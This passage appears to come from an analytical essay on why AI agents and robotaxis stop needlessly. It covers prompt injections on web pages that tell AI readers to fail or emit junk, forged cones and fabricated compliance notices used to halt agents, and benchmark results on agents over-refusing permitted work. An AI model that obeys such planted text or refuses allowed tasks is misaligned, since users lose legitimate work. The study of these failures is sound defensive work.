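Well over half of the injections, 8,894, are meant to disrupt any AI system that reads them. Nearly all of these call for useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Other purposes include restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material (4,093 injections), exposing AI visitors (3,096) and stealing information (13). Some injections have more than one purpose.

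Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Comments and other contributions from ordinary users, the kind of text that caught TomWikiAssist, made up just 1.8%. Users' true share could be higher, because the archive may underrepresent pages that require a login, where people write a great deal. But the typical injection comes from an owner trying to deter automated visitors. This is a different problem from an outsider sabotaging an agent on somebody else's site, and it raises the question of what owners are entitled to do.

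Two of the ten most widespread templates are directly relevant to stopping agents. One is an instruction to end the work with an error, and it accounts for 1,181 injections, all on five hosts. The other is a notice that an AI system has no permission to use what it has read, and it appears 326 times on 15 hosts. The notice is the closest to a false warning, although an owner may mean it sincerely and may be right.

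The count probably misses most text that triggers filters. Khodayari and colleagues searched mainly for phrases that try to override an agent's instructions, and a bare test string or a request for weapons may not contain one. Their Common Crawl pages also date from before the test string became popular in February 2026. They describe their total as a lower bound and note that Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

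About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, many of them in parts of a page that browsers never display. They also tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

To test whether the text works, the researchers took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The plain-text form keeps only the words. HTML also keeps the code that structures the page, the full server response adds technical data sent with it, and a browser snapshot records the page's structure as the browser displays it.

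| Form of the page | Model followed the injected text | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following the injected text in 8% of their plain-text runs. Across all models, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the drop to clues in the page's code, which often show that a sentence was invisible to human visitors. In plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article. In six runs, the model pointed out the injected text and obeyed it anyway.

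These percentages measure how often models followed injected instructions, not how often they stopped needlessly. If a model detected an injection and abandoned the summary, the test would not have counted that as following the injection. The test also covered one summary at a time, whereas an agent may read dozens of pages and then act on them.

For availability, the errors are more worrying than the successful injections. The models followed the injected text in 81 of the 5,200 runs, but 654 runs ended in an error, which Khodayari and colleagues attribute to pages too long for some models to take in. Part of the apparent resistance of HTML and full responses to injection therefore comes from runs that failed to finish. Of the four forms, the browser snapshot is probably the best choice, at least for an agent that mainly summarises pages, because it kept both errors and successful injections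 low.

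## Deciding when an agent should stop

An agent that stops for a forged cue has often made the right decision. Whether it has depends on the probability p that the danger is real, the harm H from going on when it is, and the cost S of a needless stop. Going on costs pH on average, because the harm follows only from a real danger. Stopping costs (1 − p)S on average, because the stop is needless only if the danger is not real. Stopping is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)S, and rearranging that gives a threshold for p:

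p* = S / (S + H)

The formula counts S only for unjustified stops. Justified stops take time too, but counting S for them as well would only change the threshold to S/H, which is almost the same when H is much larger than S.

Suppose a needless stop costs $100 and going on into a real danger costs $1,000,000. The agent should then stop for any cue whose chance of being genuine is above 100/1,000,100, or about one in 10,000. If a cue is genuine once in a thousand times, going on would cost $1,000 on average and stopping about $100, so the agent should stop.

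These figures also show why tampering is hard to prevent through design. If someone forges 30 such cues, about as many as the attacks Waymo counts in Denver, the agent stops 30 times and the operator loses $3,000. Each stop is correct given what the agent knows, so an engineer who reviewed the stops one at a time would find nothing to fix.

For an AI agent, H depends mostly on what the agent is about to do. Suppose a needless stop costs $5 of lost work. If the agent is summarising a web page and a bad summary would cost $50 to redo, the threshold for stopping is 5/55, or about 9%. If the same agent is about to delete a customer database worth $1,000,000, the threshold is about one in 200,000. A dubious compliance notice could therefore justify holding back the deletion while the agent carries on with the summary. If the agent abandons the whole task, it is applying the deletion's threshold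 to the summary as well. A general instruction to be careful can lead to the same mistake, because it makes the agent warier of harmless and dangerous actions alike.

### Checking before deciding

An agent can often check whether the danger is real before it decides. Suppose a check costs $5 and is always right. The agent then goes on if the cue is harmless and stops if it is genuine, so it pays $5 either way, compared with about $100 for stopping and $1,000 for going on without a check. With these figures, checking is the best choice whenever p is between one in 200,000 and 95%. Below that range the danger is too unlikely to justify a $5 check, and above it the agent should stop without checking.

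In practice, a check misses a real danger with probability m and wrongly confirms a harmless cue as dangerous with probability f. The average cost of checking is then C + pmH + (1 − p)fS, where C is the cost of the check itself. The table uses the same illustrative costs and adds a check that misses 1% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless cues.

| How often the cue is genuine | Go on | Stop | Perfect check | Imperfect check |
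|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $90 | $5 | $1,014 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $5 | $25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $100 | $5 | $16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $100 | $5 | $15 |

When one cue in ten is genuine, the imperfect check, which misses 1% of real dangers, has about eleven times the expected loss of stopping because it still lets too many through. When one in a thousand is genuine, the check has a lower expected loss than stopping as long as it misses less than about 8.5% of real dangers. So checks are most useful for cues that are usually harmless, and tampering produces more of those.

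A check also has to draw on something the forger doesn't control. A car that looks at the same cone again through the same cameras will probably reach the same conclusion. Records of planned roadworks are better evidence. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at UC Berkeley, points out in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that agencies working on highways already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. A cone that matches a listed closure is very likely genuine. A missing entry makes the cone more doubtful, but the car shouldn't treat it as proof of tampering, because crews also close lanes in emergencies that nobody lists in advance.

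Checks take time as well as money. If a check costs $5 plus $10 for each minute of waiting, a two-minute check costs $25 and a ten-minute check costs $105, which is more than the stop it was meant to avoid. Some places are too dangerous to wait in. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that became stranded at a rail crossing in November 2026 and reversed through the lowered gate to get clear. A car in that position needs to leave the tracks before anyone finds out what confused it.

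Too many requests can also overwhelm the people who do the checking. If they can answer 20 requests an hour and 60 cars ask within one hour, the last car waits about two hours. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's stalled cars were seeking remote confirmation from humans at intersections, according to SFist. An operator who relies on human checks has to plan for all its cars needing them at once.

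### How forged cues change the odds

Each forged cue makes the next cue of that kind less likely to be genuine. If one cue in a thousand is genuine and forgers double the total, p falls to one in 2,000. Continuing would then cost $500 on average, still five times the cost of stopping. p would reach the threshold only when there were 10,000 harmless cues for every genuine one. By then the operator would have paid $1,000,000 for 10,000 needless stops at $100 each, which equals the harm that stopping prevents. Forgers can therefore impose costs nearly as large as that harm before ignoring the cue becomes cheaper.

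The gap is far wider for cones. If nine in ten cones in a city were genuine and forgers doubled the total by adding fakes, 45% would still be genuine, which is thousands of times the threshold.

Ignoring cones is also just as dangerous to road crews when some of the cones are forged. A fleet that ignored cones would drive into as many real work zones as it would if there were no forgeries. Once the cars stopped reacting, the pranksters would presumably lose interest, so nearly all the cones the fleet then ignored would be real.

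An operator can still use a lower p when good local evidence supports it. A lone cone on a street where the same man has trapped three cars that week is more suspicious than a row of cones behind a truck with flashing lights. But even a 99% chance that the cone is fake leaves p at a hundred times the illustrative threshold. Suspicion therefore justifies checking the cone quickly, perhaps before helping any other waiting car, but not driving on without a check.

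### Costs that fall on other people

The $100 in the example covers only what the operator might pay. If passengers and other drivers lose another $400 between them, S is $500 and the threshold rises to about one in 2,000. The agent should still stop for the cue that is genuine one time in 1,000, but the margin is much smaller.

Counting delays to emergency crews can reverse the decision to stop. Suppose one needless stop in a thousand delays an ambulance, and the delay does $1,000,000 of harm on average. That adds $1,000 to the original $100, so S becomes $1,100 and the threshold rises to about 0.0011. Stopping for the same cue now costs slightly more than going on, but an operator who counted only its own $100 would keep stopping. No one has published the real proportion of needless stops that delay an ambulance, which is probably the most important missing number in the calculation.

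Such a delay occurred after the Austin shooting in March 2026, when a frozen robotaxi blocked an ambulance until a police officer drove the robotaxi out of the way, according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. A CNN investigation that SFist summarised in June drew on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos documenting hundreds of incidents of many kinds. San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to help with stalled robotaxis. The investigation also describes a lawsuit by a cyclist who alleges brain and spinal injuries from a collision with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

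In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) covers cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters and others that drove into emergency scenes. The agency rejects the defence that these are rare edge cases, but it gives no count and doesn't separate the two kinds of error. A developer who made cars stop more readily near flashing lights might therefore keep more of them out of emergency scenes but cause more of them to block first responders.

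Even so, Waymo's driverless cars have a very good crash record. Waymo reports that up to June 2026 they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer such crashes, and the company also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury. It publishes the underlying data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the insurance industry's researchers at IIHS, supports the general finding after excluding about a quarter of the reported crashes because they didn't belong in the comparison.

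But crash rates can't measure the harm from needless stops. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it leaves out delayed ambulances and collisions between other cars swerving around a stalled Waymo. The human benchmarks exclude freeways. The data also don't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping when in doubt. Software doesn't drive drunk or get distracted by a phone, so it would probably crash less than people even if it stopped less readily.

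Waymo's data may show a downside of caution. Front-to-rear injury crashes are down by 48%, the smallest improvement for any type of injury crash, and they make up almost half of all remaining injury crashes. A car that brakes when other drivers don't expect it would get hit from behind more often. However, the figures don't show which vehicle was in front or why it slowed, and a cautious car can't do much about a distracted driver behind it.

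### When robotaxis should have stopped

In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding along Highway 101 towards San Francisco when their Waymo reached a construction zone marked with signs, lights and cones. Slade told ABC7 that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, while a highway patrol car chased it and someone shouted at it to stop. He also said that the car reached 70 mph and that "no one was picking up" (The Washington Times, 2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

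Slade's ride was probably one of seven that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates to 18 May. In that document, which covers the June construction-zone recall, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that fails to recognise the zone has badly underestimated p. A car that enters the zone to avoid, say, a risky merge has compared two dangers and chosen the wrong one. The simple rule can't represent that choice, because it has only one H and assumes that stopping is harmless. On a freeway, every option needs its own estimate of harm, including stopping in fast traffic.

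Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car may be inside one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Despite these changes, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

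Also on 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding traffic behind their cars on Interstate 280 while they cleared debris, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and that an officer swerved to close the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. It then rejoined the queue. The highway patrol had not contacted Waymo beforehand, so a record of planned closures would not have helped the car, which had to recognise what the police cars were doing.

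California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

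Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers 4,488 vehicles that may enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer, who was then briefly obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers connects the freeway recall to the traffic break. But it is unclear whether either recall addresses that problem, because a line of patrol cars holding back traffic involves neither a coned-off lane nor hand signals at an intersection.

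The 11 closed-lane incidents in the freeway recall caused no collisions or injuries, but they are too few to estimate H well, because H depends on how often entering a closed lane ends in a crash. Even if one in five entries did, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing 11 in a row without a crash.

Slowing down isn't always a safe compromise either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a separate May 2026 recall of Waymo vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

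The clearest case of a car putting other people's convenience ahead of caution involves school buses. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritized moving out of the way in that situation, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

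### Caution first, or availability as part of safety

The first argument for prioritizing caution is that very small probabilities are hard to estimate. An operator would need to see about 30,000 harmless examples in a row to be reasonably sure that a cue is genuine less than once in 10,000 times. Denver has had only about 30 attacks. An engineer who wants the cars to ignore a certain kind of cone is therefore relying on a guess that may kill a road worker if it is wrong.

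Continuing when it should stop can also reduce an agent's availability. Eleven closed-lane incidents, none of which caused an injury, contributed to the loss of Waymo's freeway service in all five metro areas that had it, while years of coning have never led a regulator to suspend a company's service. If an operator relaxed its planner to get past pranksters and one of its vehicles then hit a road crew, it could lose far more driving time than it had ever lost to the pranksters.

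People who regard availability as part of safety reply that a stopped car isn't necessarily safe. If it stops on a rail crossing or in front of an ambulance, the delay is itself a danger. In its letter, NHTSA demands that driverless cars "get out of the way" of emergency crews, which a car can't do if its only response to uncertainty is to stop. In their view, it makes little sense for a company to test thoroughly whether its cars stop for real dangers but treat needless stops as a customer-service problem.

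They can also argue that people will travel by more dangerous means if robotaxis are unreliable. Waymo reports 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, so a five-mile trip that a person drives instead adds about a one in 65,000 chance of an injury crash. At an assumed $100,000 per crash, the expected cost is less than $2, which hardly affects S for a single stop. But if average human drivers covered the fleet's 4 million weekly miles, the same rates would predict about 12 more injury crashes each week. The added risk is therefore a much stronger reason to prevent fleet-wide failures than to drive past a doubtful cone.

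The disagreement is mostly about what happens after the agent stops. If a car can pull over, get an answer within a minute or two and carry on, S is small and stopping is clearly the better choice. If it can only stop in its lane and wait for someone to drive out, each needless stop puts other people at risk. The school-bus recall suggests improving stops, with a safer place to wait and a faster check, rather than giving the car a general reason to keep moving, which can override a correct stop.

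The case for caution is stronger for most AI agents, because stopping partway through a task such as writing a summary rarely hurts anyone. Agents that protect other systems are an exception. If a malware scanner fails open, letting files through unchecked when it stops, the harm from stopping includes any damage the malware then does.

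## Testing whether an agent stops without good reason

The threshold rule gives the point at which an agent should stop, but an operator still has to find out whether a particular agent stops there. Counting stops in ordinary service isn't enough, because the count includes both needless and justified stops, and often nobody knows which were which.

To test whether an agent stops without good reason, researchers start with a road scene or an office task in which continuing is safe, and confirm that the agent completes it. They then add something harmless, such as an object beside the road or a false warning in a document, and run the agent again with everything else unchanged. If the agent now stops, the stop was needless, and the addition probably caused it.

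A complete test also includes a real danger, because otherwise an agent that ignored every cone and warning would get full marks. The table shows how four simple agents would score.

| Agent | Nothing added | Harmless alarm added | Real danger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes on | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always stops | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Stops for anything alarming | Pass | Fail | Pass |
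| Distinguishes real dangers from false ones | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Tampering exploits agents that stop for anything alarming. Some published tests include no harmless alarms, so these agents would pass them.

### Finding over-cautious driving software

Wan and colleagues built their 2022 test around what they call a planning invariant, a rule about a decision that should not change. Each rule specifies a driving scenario, limits on what the surrounding objects may do, and what the car must keep doing. For example, if a car is following a lane and everything nearby is stationary and outside the lane, the car must keep driving. The limits come from ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. The researchers tested only scenes in which it was obvious whether driving was safe, so they never had to judge doubtful ones.

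The testing tool PlanFuzz generates random objects, adjusts any that break the limits, and feeds the scene to the planner. It keeps the scenes that brought the planner's code closest to a decision to stop and varies them further. With this guidance, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds when it searched at random. A general-purpose testing program found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

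The researchers tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, with two planners from different versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware. They report 11,912 starting scenes in eight scenarios in their introduction, but 28,789 scenes in their evaluation section. They found nine flaws and confirmed each by hand. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

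Only one of the nine flaws looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The rest came from settings or rules that were too cautious. For example, planners add a safety margin around each object. Each margin is sensible by itself, but the margins around several objects can together leave too little room to pass, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. In other cases, the planner wrongly expected people or vehicles to cross its path and waited for them.

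These flaws are hard to fix because a smaller margin would also let the car pass closer to real obstacles. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room, but they leave the details to future work.

The PlanFuzz results have several limits. The tool requires the planner's source code, so outsiders can't run it on a commercial fleet, and the researchers tested none. Nearly all of the work took place in simulation. In one experiment, the researchers manually drove a real car past real objects and gave the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which produced a stop decision in every frame. The flaw therefore probably doesn't depend on the simulator's perfect view of the world, but Autoware wasn't controlling the car. The test also includes no real danger, so a planner that never stopped would satisfy every rule. A developer would also need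 to test for collisions.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, combined the two. Their software counts a collision, a failed trip or a car that stays motionless for too long as a failure. In 20,635 simulated tests of a later version of Apollo, they found 520 failures with 15 underlying causes. Five of the causes only ever left the car motionless, and two only ever led to a collision.

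One of the five is a deadlock at stop signs. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine can remove that wall. If the car has to plan a new route just after its front end crosses the line, the software switches to its ordinary driving routine, so the wall stays and the car never moves again. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, all of which involved wrong settings, and saw no side effects. So developers can fix some of these flaws without making the car less careful.

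However, a time limit can't show that a stop was needless. Another of the 15 causes left the car waiting indefinitely behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection, where Apollo doesn't allow lane changes. The car was right to stop, but it should have had some way to get moving again. A planning invariant is better at identifying needless stops, while a time limit detects more of the ways a car can get stuck.

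Both of these teams tested planners that follow handwritten rules. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested three planners that learn from examples. In the dangerous scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. The control scene has the same vehicle but no pedestrian, so the car should keep driving.

A planner called LAW avoided collisions by hardly moving. Before further training, its collision-free rate in the dangerous scenes was 96.7%, by far the best of the three planners, so a safety test without the control scenes would have ranked it first. In the control scenes, its rate of unnecessary braking was 100%, and it scored 11% for forward progress. When Luo and colleagues let the planner drive through the simulation, so that each decision affected what it saw next, it hit nobody but never got past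 the danger spot.

The control scenes also mattered in training. When Luo and colleagues removed them from the training data of another planner, ReCogDrive, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress in the control scenes fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, because it had learned to brake everywhere. Its rate of unnecessary braking rose only from 0.3% to 5%, so a team that tracked only this rate would have missed most of the lost progress. Presumably the planner often drove slowly without braking hard enough to count.

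The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original version passed safely in one of five runs, and a retrained version in four of five. The retrained version drove no more slowly than the original in the control runs. Five runs are too few to prove much. If the retraining had made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 20% of the time. A version with still more training passed safely only twice.

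None of these three studies focuses on traffic cones, the object people have mostly used to stop robotaxis. An operator would have to build a cone test for its own planner.

### Whether AI agents stop when they should

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 263 pairs of software-generated tasks, such as booking travel, managing files and sending messages, in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one detail that makes it wrong to proceed, such as two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that chose at random without reading the task would average at most 25%.

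The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models correctly acted on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have completed, so failing to stop was the more common fault. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

The stakes also made little difference to how the models behaved. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Under the threshold rule, the difference should be much larger. When the trouble appeared partway through a task, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the cases in which it wrongly carried on, so missing the evidence was not the main problem.

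An operator who read these results might well tell its agent to be more careful. AgentAbstain alone wouldn't show whether the agent then stopped for false alarms, because the tasks it should complete contain none. An agent that stopped for anything alarming could therefore get an excellent score.

### False warnings and the cost of a cautious prompt

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, added false alarms to 63 AgentAbstain pairs about conflicting evidence or risks that emerge during a task. Xiao took the version of each pair that the agent should complete and put a fabricated compliance notice in text that the agent would read. The official records stayed clean, so the agent should still have completed the task, after checking the notice if necessary. In 12 pairs, the agent's tools dropped the added text before the agent could read it, which left 51 pairs.

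Three models did each task under the original instructions and again under a "caution-first" prompt, which told them to stop and report any sign of risk. Xiao counted a pair as induced over-abstention if the model passed the clean task but failed the same task with the false notice. The clean task is the control, since a failure shouldn't be attributed to the notice if the model can't do the task at all.

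| Model | Over-abstention, original prompt | Over-abstention, caution-first prompt | Clean tasks passed, original prompt | Clean tasks passed, caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

Gemini's count rose from 5 pairs to 44, while its performance on clean tasks stayed the same. A developer who tested the new prompt only on clean tasks would have concluded that the extra caution had no downside.

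The table makes GPT-5.4 look more resistant than it was. The cautious prompt also made it fail more clean tasks, and a pair with a failed clean task can't count as over-abstention. Among the pairs whose clean task it passed, its over-abstention rate rose from 14 of 45 (about 31%) to 21 of 36 (about 58%).

The prompt told the models to stop for any sign of risk, and a compliance notice is a sign of risk, even if it is false. This is a good reason not to read the 86.3% as a defect in Gemini, which may simply have followed the prompt most faithfully. The result is still just as useful to an operator, because a sensible company might write a similar prompt. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap of all 17 models, acting correctly 91.7% of the time but holding back correctly only 43.6% of the time, so an operator would have had the most reason to make it more cautious.

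Xiao also tested whether the models reacted to the facts of a risk or to the wording of a warning. In seven pairs of cases, a document was under a legal hold, so the models should have stopped. One version of each pair used warning language and the other stated the facts plainly. DeepSeek stopped in all seven cases with warning language and in none with plain facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with warning language and 48% with plain facts, and Gemini in 43% and 14%, but with so few pairs those two differences could be chance. The warnings also told the agent not to proceed, so DeepSeek may have been obeying an order rather than reacting to alarming words. In a separate set of publishing tasks, the difference vanished for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. Still, DeepSeek's result on the first seven pairs is the worst combination for an operator, because a forger could stop the agent with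 the right words and the agent would ignore a real danger that was stated plainly.

### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's defence, verify-before-abstain, uses labels in the files to show the agent how far to trust each source. A prompt also instructs the agent to check any warning from a doubtful source before stopping. The agent can check the warning against official records, with a verification tool, or against the content itself, following the principle that a check should use evidence the forger doesn't control. If the check confirms the risk, the agent should stop, even if the warning came from an untrustworthy source.

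The table shows how many tasks with a false warning each model completed, in 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Original prompt | Caution-first prompt | Verify-before-abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Document analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
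| Publishing | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |
| Publishing | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |

The defence helped every model in both sets compared with the caution-first prompt, although GPT-5.4 gained only one publishing task. It made almost no difference compared with the original prompt, under which the three models completed 69 of 93 tasks in total, against 71 with the defence. Verify-before-abstain mostly undid the damage of the cautious prompt here, which an operator could also do by deleting that prompt. The defence is therefore most useful to an operator that has a good reason to keep its agent cautious.

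To check whether the defence made agents more likely to leak secrets, Xiao ran seven document-analysis tasks that contained genuinely confidential material as a control. DeepSeek leaked it in none of them under the original prompt and in one with the defence, while GPT-5.4 leaked nothing either way. Leaks were much more common in seven publishing tasks. With the defence, Gemini's leaks fell from four to one and DeepSeek's from three to two, but GPT-5.4's rose from two to three. These numbers are too small to show whether the defence makes leaks more or less likely, but they do show that an agent can check warnings properly and still publish something it shouldn't. The comparison didn't include the caution-first prompt, so it doesn't show how many leaks that prompt would have prevented.

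The defence depends on accurate records. When Xiao falsified the trust labels in the document-analysis tasks but left the official records alone, the models still stopped in at most 20% of cases. They stopped in at least 93% when Xiao changed the records as well. Stopping was the right decision in those cases, because a real hold would look the same. Falsified labels did somewhat more harm in the publishing tasks, where Gemini's stops rose from 25% to 38%.

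Xiao also supplied the labels, so nobody had to work out which sources deserved trust. That is probably the hardest part in practice, and the injections that researchers have found on live web pages have no such labels. GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested and also judged the responses, which could have biased the results. Xiao ran each task only once in most conditions, but repeated the document-analysis tasks three times for GPT-5.4. The cautious prompt still did harm in those repeats, lowering the completion rate when there was a false warning from 64% to 31%.

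The defence also can't help when a provider's safety filter, rather than the model, cuts off the reply.

### Work that looks risky but is allowed

Agents also stop needlessly when nobody has planted anything, because some legitimate work looks dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 groups of four tasks. Tasks in a group share the same tools and basic steps, but one is ordinary and allowed, one looks risky but is allowed, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. The groups therefore cover every column of the table of four simple agents, including the harmless alarm.

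GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden. However, it completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were allowed. Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed 58.7% of the allowed tasks, about twice as many.

An agent may leave a task uncompleted because it lacks the ability, not because it is cautious. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, handled only 2.6% of all the tasks correctly, so its low score on the risky-looking ones is weak evidence of caution. The standard version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking allowed tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%, so the tasks were well within the model's ability and caution explains most of the gap. But the uncensored version was safe in only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the standard one.

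*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks and found over-refusal rates from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. The five models that most often did something unsafe were also the five that most often refused without good reason, and Mistral Large 3 was the worst on both counts. The differences between these models therefore don't fit a simple trade-off between safety and usefulness.

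The two findings are compatible. Making a given model more or less cautious reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as happened with Xiao's cautious prompt and the uncensored Qwen. A model that is better at telling real dangers from apparent ones makes fewer errors of both kinds. Operators who want fewer needless stops should look for a model with better judgement, or give the agent better evidence, before they make it less cautious.

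Yang and colleagues tried to improve judgement with a small add-on model that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far about what it may do. Across ten combinations of model and software, average completion of the allowed tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 percentage points. Average safety on the forbidden tasks rose by 5.4 points, although safety fell in two of the combinations. Unlike Xiao's defence, the add-on improved on the agents' normal performance.

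### Why harmless content leads to refusals

Safety training is part of the cause. Developers show the model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model then links refusal to everything in those requests, including the harmless parts. For instance, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also involves making a video, which is an ordinary activity.

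To test this, the researchers removed the harmful part of each training request and gave the model the rest. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these now harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% after it, even though the training had also included ordinary harmless requests to balance the harmful ones. The further the researchers moved the wording from the original, the less often the model refused, which supports their explanation.

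The remedy was to train on harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. The Llama model refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems when its safety training was balanced with about 22,000 general harmless examples, but only 1.0% when it was balanced with 248 matched ones. The matched examples also raised its compliance with one set of harmful requests from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had complied with 85.7% before any safety training. These were small open models, so the figures may not carry over to the leading ones. But Luo and colleagues found much the same with a driving planner, which braked everywhere until its training included matching scenes without the danger.

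Once a developer trains an agent on matched pairs, those pairs are no longer a fair test. Luo and colleagues held out a set of scenes from training, and the software behind AgentAbstain can generate new tasks.

Harmful text in the material an agent reads can make it refuse a harmless task, just as harmful-sounding words in a request can. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked models harmless questions and gave them documents to answer from, usually including some harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often when there was more harmful text, and most often when the subject was chemistry. Both models are small and old, but the gap between them suggests that training choices greatly affect how often a model refuses.

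The researchers cut Llama's refusal rate to 4.3% by adjusting its internal activity as it generated text. They state that the model still refuses when it should, but their main results cover only harmless questions, on which a model that answered everything would have scored even better.

Separate safety filters should also be tested as thoroughly for false alarms as for the harmful requests they miss. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) showed in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* that attackers can deliberately make such filters block harmless requests.

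### Measuring what the agent does

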